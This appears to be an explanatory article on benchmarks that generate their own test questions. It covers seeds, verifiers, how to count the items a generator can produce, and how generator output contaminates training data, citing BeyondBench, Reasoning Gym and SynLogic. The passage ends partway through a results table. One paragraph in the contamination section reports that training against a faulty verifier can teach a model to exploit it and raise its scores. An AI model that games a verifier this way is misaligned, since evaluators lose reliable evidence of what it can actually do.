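# Benchmarks that generate their own test questions, and how they become contaminated

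## What a generator-based benchmark is and how it differs from a fixed test set

A benchmark is a standard test for comparing AI systems, in which every system gets the same kind of task and is scored by the same rule. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models, the text-producing systems behind chatbots. It treated each benchmark as a task and a metric that together represent some ability. For example, in GSM8K, a collection of grade-school arithmetic word problems, the ability is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer the problems briefly, and the metric counts answers that exactly match the stored ones.

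The questions make up the test set, and an item is a single question together with its answer or a way of checking answers. Test data should be separate from the data the model trained on, a condition that *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) includes in its definition. Otherwise, a high score may reflect memory. According to Bean and colleagues, the items are in effect a sample from a much larger set of possible items, and the score is useful only as evidence about that larger set.

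Contamination occurs when test material gets into the training data. Developers train language models on huge quantities of web text, and most benchmarks are on the web. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists several routes, including benchmark files in public code repositories, blog posts that work through the problems, and developers who deliberately add test items to raise their leaderboard rank. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination*, also count reworded test items as contamination, though they concede that researchers disagree about this because recalling a paraphrase is hard to distinguish from reasoning.

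One response is to keep changing the questions, and some benchmarks do this by collecting new material written by people. According to *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), LiveCodeBench gathers fresh programming problems from three contest websites and uses their release dates so that evaluators can test a model on problems newer than its training data. *Uncheatable Eval* (2026) applies the same idea to newly published text and measures how well models predict it. In *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, Musawi and Lu (2025) object that outsiders cannot tell whether a developer kept training a model after its stated cutoff date, that new questions take labour to produce, and that difficulty may change from one year's batch to the next.

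A generator-based benchmark includes a program, the generator, that produces new test questions on demand. Its makers can create a new test in seconds without new human writing.

### From a seed to an item

Take the question "NAME has a apples and buys b more, how many now?" This is a template, a question form with slots. The generator fills NAME from a list of 20 names and fills a and b with whole numbers from 10 to 99. In pseudocode:

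```
make_item(seed, low = 10, high = 99):
    rng    = start_random_numbers(seed)
    name   = rng.pick(NAMES)              # list of 20
    a      = rng.integer(low, high)
    b      = rng.integer(low, high)
    text   = name + " has " + a + " apples and buys "
                  + b + " more, how many now?"
    answer = a + b                        # solver
    return text, answer

verify(response, answer):
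    return last_whole_number(response) == answer
```

The seed is the number from which an algorithm computes all of the generator's seemingly random choices. If seed 7 gives Maria, 34 and 58, everyone who runs this code with seed 7 will always get the question about Maria's apples, with the answer 92. The limits `low` and `high` are parameter settings. Raising them to 1000 and 9999 produces a harder test from the same template.

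The solver works out the correct answer, which here takes a single addition. Often it cannot be so simple. Saxton, Grefenstette and colleagues (2019) found in *Analysing Mathematical Reasoning Abilities of Neural Models* that equations with random coefficients rarely have whole-number solutions, so for most question types they drew the answer first and built a question to fit it.

The verifier is the code that decides whether a response is correct. The one above reads only the last number written in digits, so it accepts "34 + 58 = 92" but rejects "ninety-two" and "92, up from 34". Some tasks have no single stored answer to compare against. A puzzle that asks for any valid route through a maze needs a verifier that follows the route and checks each step. *BeyondBench*, a 2025 suite of generated reasoning problems, requires every problem to have either one solution or a complete list of solutions.

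A generator also differs from a language model asked to rewrite old test questions, because the generator's code computes the answer. A language model can easily vary the wording, but nothing guarantees that the results are correct, and the same is true of new questions it writes. LatestEval uses language models to write reading comprehension questions about recent text from sources such as the BBC. Chen and colleagues cite a human check which found that about 10% of its samples were unfaithful to the text or not properly answerable.

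### A short history

Generated tests are older than today's language models. In *Towards AI-Complete Question Answering* (2015), Weston, Bordes and colleagues published bAbI, a set of 20 small reading tasks. A program simulated characters who walk between rooms and pick things up, then generated short sentences describing the events and questions about where someone or something was. Since the program tracked every object, it always had the true answer. In 2019, Saxton and colleagues at DeepMind released a generator for school mathematics, with two million training questions for each type of problem, or module. To keep nearly all test questions out of the training set, they made sure that each had at most a one in 100 million chance of appearing in any single draw, so two million draws would be expected to produce at most 2% of the test questions. In both projects, models were meant to train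 on the generator's output. *Enhancing the Transformer with Explicit Relational Encoding for Math Problem Solving* (2019), for instance, reports merging the training questions from all 56 of DeepMind's modules into one training set.

The clearest early evidence that fresh test items can reveal poor generalization came from video games. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced CoinRun, a platform game in which a seed determines each level. Agents that learned by trial and reward on fewer than 4,000 levels did substantially worse on new ones. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) extended the approach to 16 games under the name Procgen. By default, agents were trained on 500 levels, selected by seed, and tested on the full range of levels. In some games, closing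 the gap between training and test scores took as many as 10,000 training levels. In the same study, agents trained on levels in one fixed order handled the first several well but had learned almost nothing that helped them on levels in random order.

*Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (Mohanty, Kolobov and colleagues, 2021) describes a 2020 competition whose organisers made four extra games that no participant could see, ran each team's training code on them, and gave them half the weight in the second-round score. The four games are an early example of a held-out family, meaning a template or task type that the evaluator keeps out of everything published, including code.

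From about 2023, researchers applied the method to language models, which have already been trained on unknown data by the time they are tested. Chen and colleagues survey several of these generators. DyVal generates a random graph of calculations and describes it in words, and the model must compute the final value. S3Eval generates random database tables and random queries to run on them. GSM-Symbolic turns GSM8K-style word problems into templates much like the apples question. Reasoning Gym (2025) is a library of generators meant for both training and testing. It is used to train models through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a verifier scores the model's answers and the training rewards the correct ones.

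More recently, language models have begun to write the test code. In *Investigating Advanced Reasoning of Large Language Models via Black-Box Environment Interaction*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) used one model to write an environment from a plain description, a second to try it out and a third to repair it. Their benchmark, ORACLE, has 96 such environments.

### Fixed and generated tests compared

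The most obvious advantage of a generator is the number of questions it can produce. The apples template alone yields 20 × 90 × 90 = 162,000 different questions, and a larger sample means a smaller statistical error in the score. But all 162,000 questions ask for the sum of two two-digit numbers. A few hundred questions written by different people may cover a much wider range of problems. A generator's coverage depends on its item space, meaning the set of different items it can produce and the probability of each, which can be large but still monotonous.

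A stronger argument for generators is that they let the evaluator control difficulty. Bean and colleagues give the example of a benchmark that borrows its questions from an exam taken without calculators. The examiners chose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so the results do not predict how a model copes with larger numbers. With a generator, the evaluator can change a setting to test this. The setting controls the average difficulty, but individual items still vary. Procgen has an easy and a hard setting, and Cobbe and colleagues note that levels vary widely in difficulty within both. Similarly, one seed for the apples question may produce 20 + 30 and the next 78 + 94.

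Human-written questions are expensive to collect and check, and each additional question adds to the expense, whereas a generator costs a good deal to write but almost nothing to run. A wrong answer key in a fixed test spoils one question, but an error in a generator's solver can spoil every question from that template, and nobody is likely to read 162,000 questions to find it. Even careful builders may be unable to guarantee that every generated item is valid. Cobbe and colleagues believed that more than 99% of levels in each Procgen game could be completed, but they could not guarantee that all of them could.

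Generated text tends to lack variety. The bAbI stories used a vocabulary of about 150 words and typically had four characters, six places and three objects. Saxton and colleagues acknowledged that questions from human contributors vary more in language and problem type. They did not expect a model trained only on their data to do well on real mathematics exams, because the wording of their questions was so restricted. Fixed tests are not necessarily realistic either. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used complete real-world tasks.

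The range of testable skills has a harder limit, because a program must be able to check whether an answer is right. Arithmetic, logic puzzles, code execution and games meet this requirement, but judging an essay, advising a patient or recalling an obscure historical fact mostly do not, so people still have to write those questions. Interactive tasks extend the range somewhat. In ORACLE, a model can query a hidden rule, such as a cipher or a circuit, for a set number of turns. The score depends on how well the model predicts the rule's output for new inputs or, in some tasks, on whether it solves a puzzle or beats an opponent. This tests how a model chooses its experiments, which a single written question can hardly do.

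Reproducing a generated test requires the seed, the settings and the exact version of the code, whereas a fixed test requires only the original file and the scoring rule. Even if a maintainer only reorders the list of names, seed 7 no longer gives Maria. OpenAI left known faults in Procgen unfixed so that published results would stay reproducible.

### Reproducing a score and regenerating the test

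An evaluator who publishes a generated test's seed, settings and code lets anyone check a score, but also lets anyone regenerate the test and train on it. Evaluators therefore distinguish public seeds from private seeds, which they withhold. Keeping a seed private protects the particular items it generates, but outsiders cannot check the score. It also does not stop a developer from running the public code with other seeds.

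Training can expose a model to a generator-based benchmark in two ways. In exact-item contamination, the training data included the test item itself, such as the question about Maria with 34 and 58 apples, and perhaps its answer, 92. In same-generator training, the model trained on other items from the benchmark's generator or a re-implementation of it, such as 10,000 other apple questions. A fresh seed addresses the first problem if the item space is large enough that a new item is unlikely to repeat an old one, but not the second, because every new item has the same form as the training items. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from a group of government bodies, covers both in its warning that training on a benchmark's "contents or formats" may raise scores.

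Chen and colleagues ask whether a public generator can still measure ability once developers train on its output. They propose measuring the collision rate, the share of items that two independent runs of the generator have in common. This is a sensible check for repeated items, but they can't use it to answer their question, because a generator with a collision rate of zero may still be easy to learn.

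In one CoinRun experiment, Cobbe and colleagues gave agents an unlimited supply of levels. Each agent encountered roughly two million levels, none of them from the test set, and these agents got the best test scores. This was a success because the aim was an agent that can play CoinRun. A language-model benchmark is usually presented as measuring something broader, such as reasoning. Heavy practice on one generator could raise the score through shallow generalization, in which a model improves on unseen items from the same benchmark but not on related benchmarks.

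Familiar material can affect scores even when a test looks too varied to memorise. Musawi and Lu built a test from Caesar ciphers, which move each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, and argued that contamination should give no advantage because the supply of texts is endless. In December 2024 they tested GPT-4o, then a leading OpenAI model. With ordinary English words and the simplest prompt, it got 82% right at a shift of three places, the most common shift on the web, but only 34% at a shift of nine. With nonsense words it got 16% and 18%. The samples were small, at 25 texts of each kind, but the pattern fits their suggestion that the model had memorised how common words look under the familiar shift, which weakens their claim that the test resists contamination. The English alphabet also allows only 25 shifts, so a developer could train a model on all of them.

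## Building the generator and counting how many different questions it can produce

To build a generator, a developer first chooses which settings can vary and how far. The program then draws settings and a seed, makes a question, solves it, checks that the verifier can mark it fairly, and throws away repeats. *BeyondBench* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025), which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, describes most of these steps in detail. The benchmark has 44 tasks, of which 29 are easy exercises on numbers, such as sorting a list or finding its median. Five are types of number sequence, in 49 variations, and ten are types of puzzle, including Sudoku and Tower of Hanoi, in 68 variations. The headline figure of 117 variations is the sum of 49 and 68. By April 2026 the public package had grown to 79 tasks and 138 variations, according to the developers' description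 on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software.

### From settings to a checked answer

The settings control the size of each problem. The arithmetic tasks in BeyondBench have settings for the length of the list (8 to 64 numbers) and the range of the values (−1,000 to 1,000). Tower of Hanoi has a setting for the number of disks. The player must move a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 8 disks take 255 moves and 12 take 4,095.

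Long answers may not fit into a model's output, so Srivastava and colleagues estimate the length in advance, at about 12 tokens (word fragments) per move. If the total exceeds 85% of the model's limit, the program cuts the size of the problem by a fifth and tries again. This avoids penalising a model for running out of room. But a model with a low limit gets smaller puzzles, drawn from a smaller set of possible questions, so two models' scores may not come from the same test.

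For the arithmetic tasks, the generator can draw random numbers and compute the answer. But a random puzzle often has no solution or too many, so for most puzzles the generator starts from the answer, as Saxton and colleagues did with their equations. One such task is Boolean satisfiability, or SAT, in which the model must find true-or-false values for variables that satisfy a list of clauses such as "x1 or not x2 or x3". The generator picks the values first, writes random clauses, and changes any clause that those values violate. For a logic puzzle about who owns what, it starts from a complete arrangement and adds true clues until no other arrangement fits.

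The Sudoku generator uses a solver to guarantee that each puzzle has only one answer. It fills in a complete grid and then blanks cells one at a time. After each blank, the solver searches for solutions and stops once it has found two. If there are two, the program puts the digit back and tries a different cell. Stopping at two saves a great deal of time, because a second solution is enough to show that the answer isn't unique.

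Other puzzles have several correct answers. There are 92 ways to place eight queens on a chessboard so that none attacks another, and BeyondBench stores them all and accepts any of them. SAT problems need no stored list, because the verifier can check the model's values against each clause. A third option is to ask for a quantity that is the same for every correct solution. For example, several orders of multiplying a chain of matrices may tie for the fewest scalar multiplications, so the model must report that number rather than an order.

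Srivastava and colleagues claim that their verification has "zero false positives or negatives", but their description of the graph-colouring task contradicts this. The task is to colour the points of a network so that no two linked points match, using as few colours as possible. The verifier compares the model's number of colours with the minimum, but the generator only estimates that minimum for dense random networks, and for some others it uses an upper limit from a theorem. If the figure is too low, the verifier rejects even the best possible colouring, and if it is too high, the verifier accepts a colouring that uses more colours than necessary. The networks have at most 28 points, so an exact solver could find the true minimum, or the question could state the number of colours and ask for any valid colouring.

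### Four ways to count

A generator whose settings have fixed limits can produce only a finite number of problems, so Srivastava and colleagues' claim that their program generates "an unbounded number of novel problems" can't be literally true. The actual number depends on what counts as a different problem.

Seeds are the simplest thing to count. A common seed size is 32 bits, which gives 2³² possible values, or about 4.3 billion. With fixed settings, no template can produce more than about 4.3 billion different items from a 32-bit seed, however many slots it has. If the program generates a whole test from one seed, each position in the test has at most that many versions.

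Many seeds may give the same text. The apples template from the previous section has 162,000 different texts, so on average about 26,500 of the 32-bit seeds produce each one. Changing Maria to another name changes the text but not the sum, so these texts contain only 8,100 different problems, one for each ordered pair of numbers. If 34 + 58 and 58 + 34 count as the same problem, there are 4,095.

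To see why this matters, suppose that a model has trained on M random samples from a generator with N equally likely items. A single sample misses a particular item with probability 1 − 1/N, and all M samples miss it with probability (1 − 1/N) to the power M, which is very close to exp(−M/N). On average, then, the share of a fresh test that the model has already seen is

1 − exp(−M/N).

When M is much smaller than N, this is roughly M/N. With 10,000 training samples from the apples template, the result depends heavily on what counts as the same item:

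| What counts as a different item | Number of items | Share of a fresh test already seen |
|---|---|---|
| The text | 162,000 | 6% |
| The pair of numbers, whatever the name | 8,100 | 71% |
| The pair of numbers, whatever the name or order | 4,095 | 91% |

A new seed would therefore give this model a test made up mostly of new texts and old sums.

The formula holds only if all items are equally likely, and often they are not. In one BeyondBench task, the model must say whether the first of two numbers is greater than, less than or equal to the second. The generator makes each answer correct a third of the time, so that a model can't do well by never answering "equal". If the numbers run from −1,000 to 1,000, only 2,001 of the roughly 4 million possible pairs are equal, but they make up a third of the test. After 10,000 random training samples, a model would have seen 81% of the equal pairs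 and 0.2% of the rest, so it would already have seen 27% of the questions in a fresh test. The formula with N = 4 million gives 0.25%, which is about a hundred times too low.

The fourth count therefore weights items by probability. If item i has probability pᵢ, the share of a fresh test already seen is the sum of pᵢ × (1 − exp(−M pᵢ)) over all items. A convenient summary is the chance that two independent draws give the same item, which is the sum of the squared probabilities. The reciprocal of this chance is the effective number of items. For the comparison task, the effective number is about 18,000, so two draws from the 4 million pairs match as often as they would if there were 18,000 equally likely pairs.

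A builder can also cap the probability of the most common question directly, as Saxton and colleagues did. Unlike a large total count, such a cap guarantees a limit on how much of a test the training samples can cover, however uneven the probabilities are.

### The collision argument

Srivastava and colleagues rely mainly on a calculation to argue that BeyondBench resists contamination. They state that every task has more than 10¹⁵ possible instances and that any practical training corpus has fewer than 10¹² entries. They conclude that the chance that a generated item matches something in the corpus is below 10¹² / 10¹⁵, or one in a thousand.

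The 10¹⁵ figure is the number of inputs, which are combinations of settings and seeds. The authors infer that two different inputs give the same problem with probability at most 10⁻¹⁵, but that would require 10¹⁵ distinct problems, and different inputs can produce the same problem. With a 64-bit seed, the apples template would have 1.8 × 10¹⁹ inputs, but two random seeds would still produce the same text once in 162,000 tries.

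It also needs those items to be about equally likely. The paper's appendix on why fixed benchmarks leak gives the probability of at least one overlap as 1 − (1 − q)ᴹ, where q is the chance that a single training sample is one of the test items and M is the number of training samples. According to the appendix, popular sources and duplicated text usually push q above the uniform estimate. The same caution applies to a generator that produces some items more often than others.

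Even if both conditions hold, the one-in-a-thousand limit applies only to a single item. BeyondBench tests open models on 1,000 items per variation. At the limit, a test of that size would contain one match on average and have a 63% chance of containing at least one. One remembered item in 1,000 can raise a score by at most 0.1 percentage points, so it would hardly affect the results, but the limit doesn't show that the test is uncontaminated.

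To reach the limit in this calculation, a developer would have to train on a trillion items from one generator. If the developer trained on a million items instead, and the generator could produce 10¹⁵ equally likely items, each test item would have a one-in-a-billion chance of matching a training item. Random overlap is not a serious concern for tasks that really have that many possible items.

Not every task does, even by the paper's own figures. The paper estimates that the four tasks on pairs of numbers, which include subtraction and division, have about 10¹² possible questions. For puzzles that ask for a number with given remainders, its formula gives about 10¹⁰, though the paper claims only more than 10⁹. Neither figure gives a useful limit for a corpus of 10¹² items. Still, if all questions were equally likely, a million random samples would cover only about one in a million of the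 number pairs and one in ten thousand of the remainder puzzles.

The calculation also assumes that the training samples are independent of the test. Srivastava and colleagues published both their code and their evaluation seed, 42, so someone could regenerate the test items and put them online, however large the item space is. The developers' promise of "Zero risk of data contamination", which is still in the description on Ecosyste.ms, is therefore much stronger than the calculation supports. In the paper, they limit the claim to memorising exact instances and treat learning a method from similar problems as legitimate.

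### Recounting two puzzles

For Tower of Hanoi, Srivastava and colleagues count more than 10¹⁸ instances, based on 3 to 12 disks, peg labels from a set of 26 characters, and random starting positions. Each disk can start on any of the three pegs, and the rules fix the order of the disks on each peg, so n disks have 3ⁿ starting positions. For 3 to 12 disks, that adds up to 797,148 starting positions. There are 26 × 25 × 24 = 15,600 ways to label the three pegs. With a fixed goal, that makes about 1.2 × 10¹⁰ different puzzles, roughly one 80-millionth of the stated figure. Even if the goal could also be any position, the total would be about 5 × 10¹⁵.

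The paper's appendix on the task also gives a count far below 10¹⁸, because it describes a much smaller generator, with 3 to 8 disks that always start on peg A and finish on peg C. A table lists 48 instances, from eight disk counts and six orders of the peg labels, although 3 to 8 is only six disk counts. Elsewhere, the paper also counts changes in notation and gives a total of "over 288". All of these instances are versions of the same six puzzles, one for each disk count, with different labels and notation.

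They then count the move sequences that a solver might try. They put this at 3 to the power (2ⁿ − 1) for n disks, which passes 10¹⁸ at six disks. But these sequences are possible answers, almost all of them wrong, so they don't add questions to the test or make the right answers harder to memorise. The six solutions total 498 moves, and the authors estimate that storing them would take about 10,000 bits, or little more than a kilobyte.

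The published verifier fits the smaller generator. It starts with every disk on peg A and accepts only solutions of exactly 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so it would reject a correct, shorter solution from a random starting position. If the program uses random starts, it must have a different verifier.

The larger version would also repeat puzzles more often than its total suggests. If each disk count from 3 to 12 is equally likely, a tenth of the items have three disks, and three disks have only 27 starting positions. After training on 10,000 random samples, a model would already have seen about 43% of the puzzles in a fresh test, possibly with other letters on the pegs. If all 797,148 positions were equally likely, the figure would be about 1%.

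The queens puzzle has a similar problem. The paper's count of instances is the number of solutions multiplied by the eight rotations and reflections of the board. But on an empty board, the question depends only on the board's size and the rule variant, and the appendix lists four sizes. Among 1,000 items from one variant, each question would appear about 250 times. The main text mentions optional starting constraints, which would add questions, but the appendix describes the boards as empty.

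SAT, by contrast, can have a huge item space. With 10 variables and 30 clauses of three variables each, the paper's formula gives about 10⁹¹ formulas (the paper reports 10⁸⁴). But the smallest problems it describes have three variables and five clauses. If every clause uses all three variables, there are only eight possible clauses and 8⁵ = 32,768 ordered lists of five. A total for the whole task would hide this small count, because the largest setting accounts for nearly all of the total. It is better to count each setting separately and publish the smallest figure along with the largest.

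### Why renaming and reordering add little

Srivastava and colleagues list transformations of this kind among their three guarantees against contamination. The generator can rename the variables in a SAT problem, shuffle its clauses or swap the digits in a Sudoku, and each change produces a new text. A completed Sudoku grid has 9! × 6⁸ × 2, or about 1.2 × 10¹², versions that differ only in the choice of digits and the arrangement of rows and columns. (Srivastava and colleagues give 1.2 × 10⁹, which seems to be an arithmetic slip.) There are 6.67 × 10²¹ completed grids, but only about 5.5 billion are essentially different if all versions of a grid count as one. Sudoku still has a large item space, because each grid can yield many puzzles depending on which cells are blank.

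An annual competition for SMT solvers provides a good test of whether such changes hide a problem. These programs decide whether a set of logical and arithmetical constraints can all hold at once. The organisers took the problems from a public library, so a dishonest entrant could have looked up the answers. From 2011 they scrambled every problem before the contest by replacing all names with x1, x2 and so on, shuffling declarations and constraints, reordering the terms of sums, and randomly turning "a < b" into "b > a".

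*Scrambling and Descrambling SMT-LIB Benchmarks* (Weber, 2016) showed that this scrambling was almost useless. Weber modified the scrambler to sort wherever it had previously shuffled and to write all inequalities in the same direction. A problem and all its scrambled versions then produced the same text, called a normal form. Weber computed the normal form of every competition problem in advance and stored a short digital fingerprint of each one with its answer. The resulting "solver" only had to convert a scrambled problem to its normal form and look up the answer.

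It answered all 154,238 problems from the 2015 competition correctly, in a total of 7,729 seconds. Weber added up the best time that any real entrant had achieved on each problem and got 1,721,874 seconds, about 223 times as long. On 482 problems, no entrant finished within the time limit. Weber had no reason to think that anyone had cheated in this way.

The scrambler's weakness was that it numbered the names in the order they appeared in the original, so anyone with the library could reproduce the numbering. Weber proposed shuffling the names as well, and proved that matching two scrambled problems would then be as hard as graph isomorphism, the problem of deciding whether two networks are identical apart from the names of their points. Nobody knew of a fast method that worked for every network. But the proof concerns only the worst case, and Weber cautioned that many of the problems in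 the library might still be easy to match.

This result shows that a large number of surface versions is poor evidence that a problem is new. It does not measure how often a language model would recognise a renamed puzzle from its training data, because a model does not look up fingerprints. Renaming also does little against a model that has learned to ignore names, as any competent solver of apples questions must. When estimating an item space, it is safer to count normal forms and treat the extra texts as a bonus.

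### Removing duplicates

An honest builder can use the same technique. The program reduces each new item to its normal form, takes a fingerprint and compares it with those already on file. The file should cover the rest of the test, any published examples, and the training set if the builder releases one. Among the solver library's 196,375 single-question problems, Weber found 21,084 duplicates by comparing exact texts and 30,799 by comparing normal forms. One problem appeared in 1,499 versions. Matching also settled 119 problems with previously unknown answers, which turned out to be copies of problems with known answers.

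BeyondBench's published procedure doesn't compare new problems with earlier ones. It generates a problem, skips it if it has no solution, and otherwise gives it to the model. The lack of a comparison makes no practical difference for long lists of random numbers, but it does for Tower of Hanoi.

Repeats can be common even in small samples. For *LoGRA*, a study of how to train models with less memory, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) generated 5,000 training problems and 25 evaluation problems for each of eight tasks from the generator library Reasoning Gym, using the default difficulty. They removed duplicate training questions and any overlap between the two sets. Four tasks kept all 5,000 training problems, but a task about ordering the words of a sentence kept only 4,334, and one about decoding messages hidden in emoji kept 4,752. In total, 38,948 of 40,000 training problems and 193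 of 200 evaluation problems remained.

These losses give an estimate of how many different items a generator can produce, which is useful when the generator is too complicated to count them by hand. If N items are equally likely, M draws should produce about N × (1 − exp(−M/N)) different ones. The sentence task produced 4,334 different items from 5,000 draws, which implies an N of roughly 17,000. The same calculation gives about 49,000 for the emoji task. If some items are more likely than others, the true totals are larger, but samples of this size will still contain about as many repeats as these estimates suggest.

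The evaluation problems provide a rough check. With N at 17,000, about a quarter of new sentence questions should already be among the 5,000 training draws, and the filter removed four of that task's 25 evaluation problems. For the emoji task, the predicted share is a tenth, and the filter removed three of 25. Without the filter, Zhang and colleagues' experiment would have had exact-item contamination, even though they had generated all the questions themselves.

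Removing duplicates usually makes the test harder on average than the generator's settings imply, because easy settings tend to have the fewest possible items and so have the most duplicates removed. A builder can correct this by deciding how many different items each setting should have and drawing until there are enough. If a setting can't produce that many, as when the builder wants 100 different three-disk puzzles but only 27 starting positions exist, it has to contribute fewer items or be dropped. The builder should also record which draws were kept. Otherwise, someone who reruns the generator with the same seed will get the duplicates too, and the test will be different.

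## How generators and their output get into training data

Benchmark builders can remove duplicates only from files they have, and they usually do not have other people's training data. Test material can get into that data in five ways. A developer may train on published samples, use the generator itself as a training environment, or write a new version of it. The generator's source code may be part of a large collection of training text. Finally, evaluators send their questions to a model's provider whenever they test a model that runs on the provider's computers.

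### Published samples

Benchmark builders often publish a file of ready-made questions along with the code, and anyone can copy the file. Saxton and colleagues released the training questions from DeepMind's mathematics generator, along with 10,000 test questions for each module. In 2020 EleutherAI, a group of volunteer researchers, added these questions to the Pile, an 825 GiB text collection for training language models.

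Gao, Biderman and colleagues (2021) included the mathematics questions in *The Pile* on purpose. They suggested that language models might be weak at mathematics partly because they had been trained on too few problems, and hoped that adding some would help. The questions take up 7.75 GiB. A model that makes one full pass through the Pile is trained on them twice, and they make up 1.24% of its training text. *Datasheet for the Pile* (Biderman, Bicheno and Gao, 2022) lists GPT-Neo, GPT-J and Jurassic-1 among the models trained on the collection.

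It is unclear which of DeepMind's files the Pile includes. Gao and colleagues mention the "Easy, Medium, and Hard components", which appear to be the training questions, but according to the datasheet, the Pile contains the entire dataset. If it includes the test files, models trained on the Pile have exact-item contamination on DeepMind's published test. If not, they have had same-generator training, and up to 2% of the test questions may be in the training files anyway. The size of the data can't settle this, because the ordinary test questions would add only about 0.5%. Divided among the 112 million training questions in the 56 modules, the total size is about 74 characters each, a plausible length for a short question and its answer.

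Gao and colleagues also compared small models trained on the Pile with similar models trained on web text alone. The Pile models did better on every part of the collection, including the mathematics. Their training data included questions from the same generator as the mathematics test, and some test questions were probably identical to training questions. The team checked only for duplicates of whole documents, each containing roughly 110 questions, so the same question could appear in both a training document and a test document. Repeats were likely among the easiest questions, because Saxton and colleagues allowed the generator to produce a given training question with a probability of up to one in a thousand.

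Another case is Olmo, a family of open models whose training data contained puzzles from the ZebraLogic benchmark. Sample questions on ordinary web pages can also enter training data without anyone knowing. Gao and colleagues built the Pile's main web component by randomly picking 22 of 3,679 blocks of a public web archive and filtering the pages with software, so nobody decided whether to include a particular test question.

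### The generator as a training environment

Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025) released *Reasoning Gym*, a library of more than 100 generators with verifiers, covering areas such as algebra, geometry, logic, graphs and games. Each generator has settings for difficulty, such as the number of points in a graph. Other settings change the structure of the problem or only its presentation, such as the variable names.

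The developers tested existing models on the hard settings, where OpenAI's o3-mini scored highest, at 63.5%. They also trained small models on the tasks, and the gains partly carried over to other benchmarks. Their main motive was a shortage of training data. RLVR needs questions with checkable answers, and they considered human-written questions too expensive and web text too unreliable to supply enough of them.

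Stojanovski and colleagues also claim that the library "eliminates memorization concerns" because no two generated items are identical. This is wrong for some tasks, from which Zhang and colleagues removed repeated items. A model can also learn from questions that never repeat. *TRON* (2026) makes a similar claim for 520 generators of visual puzzles, on the grounds that there is no fixed set of items for a later model to absorb. But a later model can train on the generators, which include familiar puzzles such as Sudoku, Sokoban and Tower of Hanoi.

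The chipmaker NVIDIA used Reasoning Gym to train a model with 120 billion parameters. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) reports that the model's main RLVR stage combined 21 environments and 37 datasets. *Multi-Environment RLVR (Stages 1.1–1.3)*, a page of NVIDIA's technical documentation, lists Reasoning Gym among them, along with mathematics, coding, safety and tool use. The company found that training on a single environment made the model much worse on other benchmarks, whereas training on all the environments at once gave stable gains.

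NVIDIA trained Nemotron 3 Super on Reasoning Gym but gives no Reasoning Gym score for it, so the company has not presented practice as a test result. However, anyone who uses Reasoning Gym to compare Nemotron 3 Super with a model that never trained on the library will get a misleading result. NVIDIA's one-line description doesn't say which tasks, settings or seeds it used, but the company released most of the environments along with training data, which outsiders can inspect.

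According to NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for NeMo Gym, its library of environments, the version released with Nemotron 3 Super added a connection to Reasoning Gym. The next version added more than 70 environments, including established benchmarks, such as Tau2, and environments used to train Nemotron. When the same library runs both benchmarks and training environments, using a test for training takes very little extra work.

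In research on training methods, using one generator for both training and testing is often reasonable, because every method trains on the same kind of questions. *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations* (2026) describes training on 1,200 puzzles per difficulty level from each of three Reasoning Gym generators and testing on 96 per level. One task is the zebra puzzle, in which clues about neighbours, pets and colours determine who lives in which house. Its harder test level has one more characteristic per person than any puzzle in training. This tests whether the model can handle larger puzzles, but only of the same type.

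Such experiments can also make some seeds unsuitable for testing the models they train. *Sequential Beats Joint* (2026) uses a training set of 20,000 items per task from Reasoning Gym's official generators, all drawn with seed 1. An evaluator who chose seed 1 with the same settings and code version would test a model from that study on its own training items. Other small seeds may be no safer, because some generators create item number i from the seed plus i. With such a generator, 20,000 items from seed 1 would include every item of a 1,000-question test from seed 42.

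RLVR with a benchmark's verifier can also teach a model to exploit the verifier's faults. *Reasoning Core* (Sileo, Lacombe and Kachler, 2026) audited Reasoning Gym and found serious defects in 13 of 105 tasks, including a verifier that gave full marks for any answer that wasn't empty. If the test uses the same verifier, exploiting such a fault raises the model's score, even on questions it has never seen.

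### Rebuilt generators

Keeping a generator private does not prevent this kind of practice, because a programmer can often work out the rules from published questions. To train models on logic puzzles, Liu, Fan and colleagues (2025) took some of the tasks in *SynLogic* from existing benchmarks, including BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a set of 23 reasoning tasks, and its more difficult successor, BIG-Bench Extra Hard (BBEH). They found that almost none of the benchmarks had public generation code, so they wrote their own for 33 of their 35 tasks. For the other two, zebra puzzles and the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI, they used existing public data.

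For each task, the researchers identified the settings that control difficulty, such as the size of a Sudoku grid, and wrote a generator and a verifier. They capped difficulty at the hardest level where at least one of two strong models, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, could solve a problem within ten attempts. They then used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) to train two Qwen2.5 base models, which had learned to continue text but not to follow instructions. The 7-billion-parameter model trained on about 16,000 puzzles, and the 32-billion-parameter model on about 33,000.

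Liu and colleagues acknowledge that several tasks overlap with BBEH and with KOR-Bench, a benchmark of reasoning under unfamiliar rules. They argue that identical questions are very unlikely because the number of possible puzzles is so large, and report that they checked and found "no identical samples". Their results, as percentages of correct answers, include the Instruct versions of the same models, which Qwen's developers had trained to follow instructions:

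| Model | SynLogic's own validation puzzles | KOR-Bench | BBEH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B base | 2.8 | 11.6 | 3.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B Instruct | 9.0 | 38.6 | 12.4 |
| SynLogic-7B | 44.4 | 48.1 | 8.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B base | 1.6 | 10.9 | 3.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B Instruct | 12.0 | 54.7 | 17.5 |
| SynLogic-32B | 52.9 | 62.2 | 25.5 |

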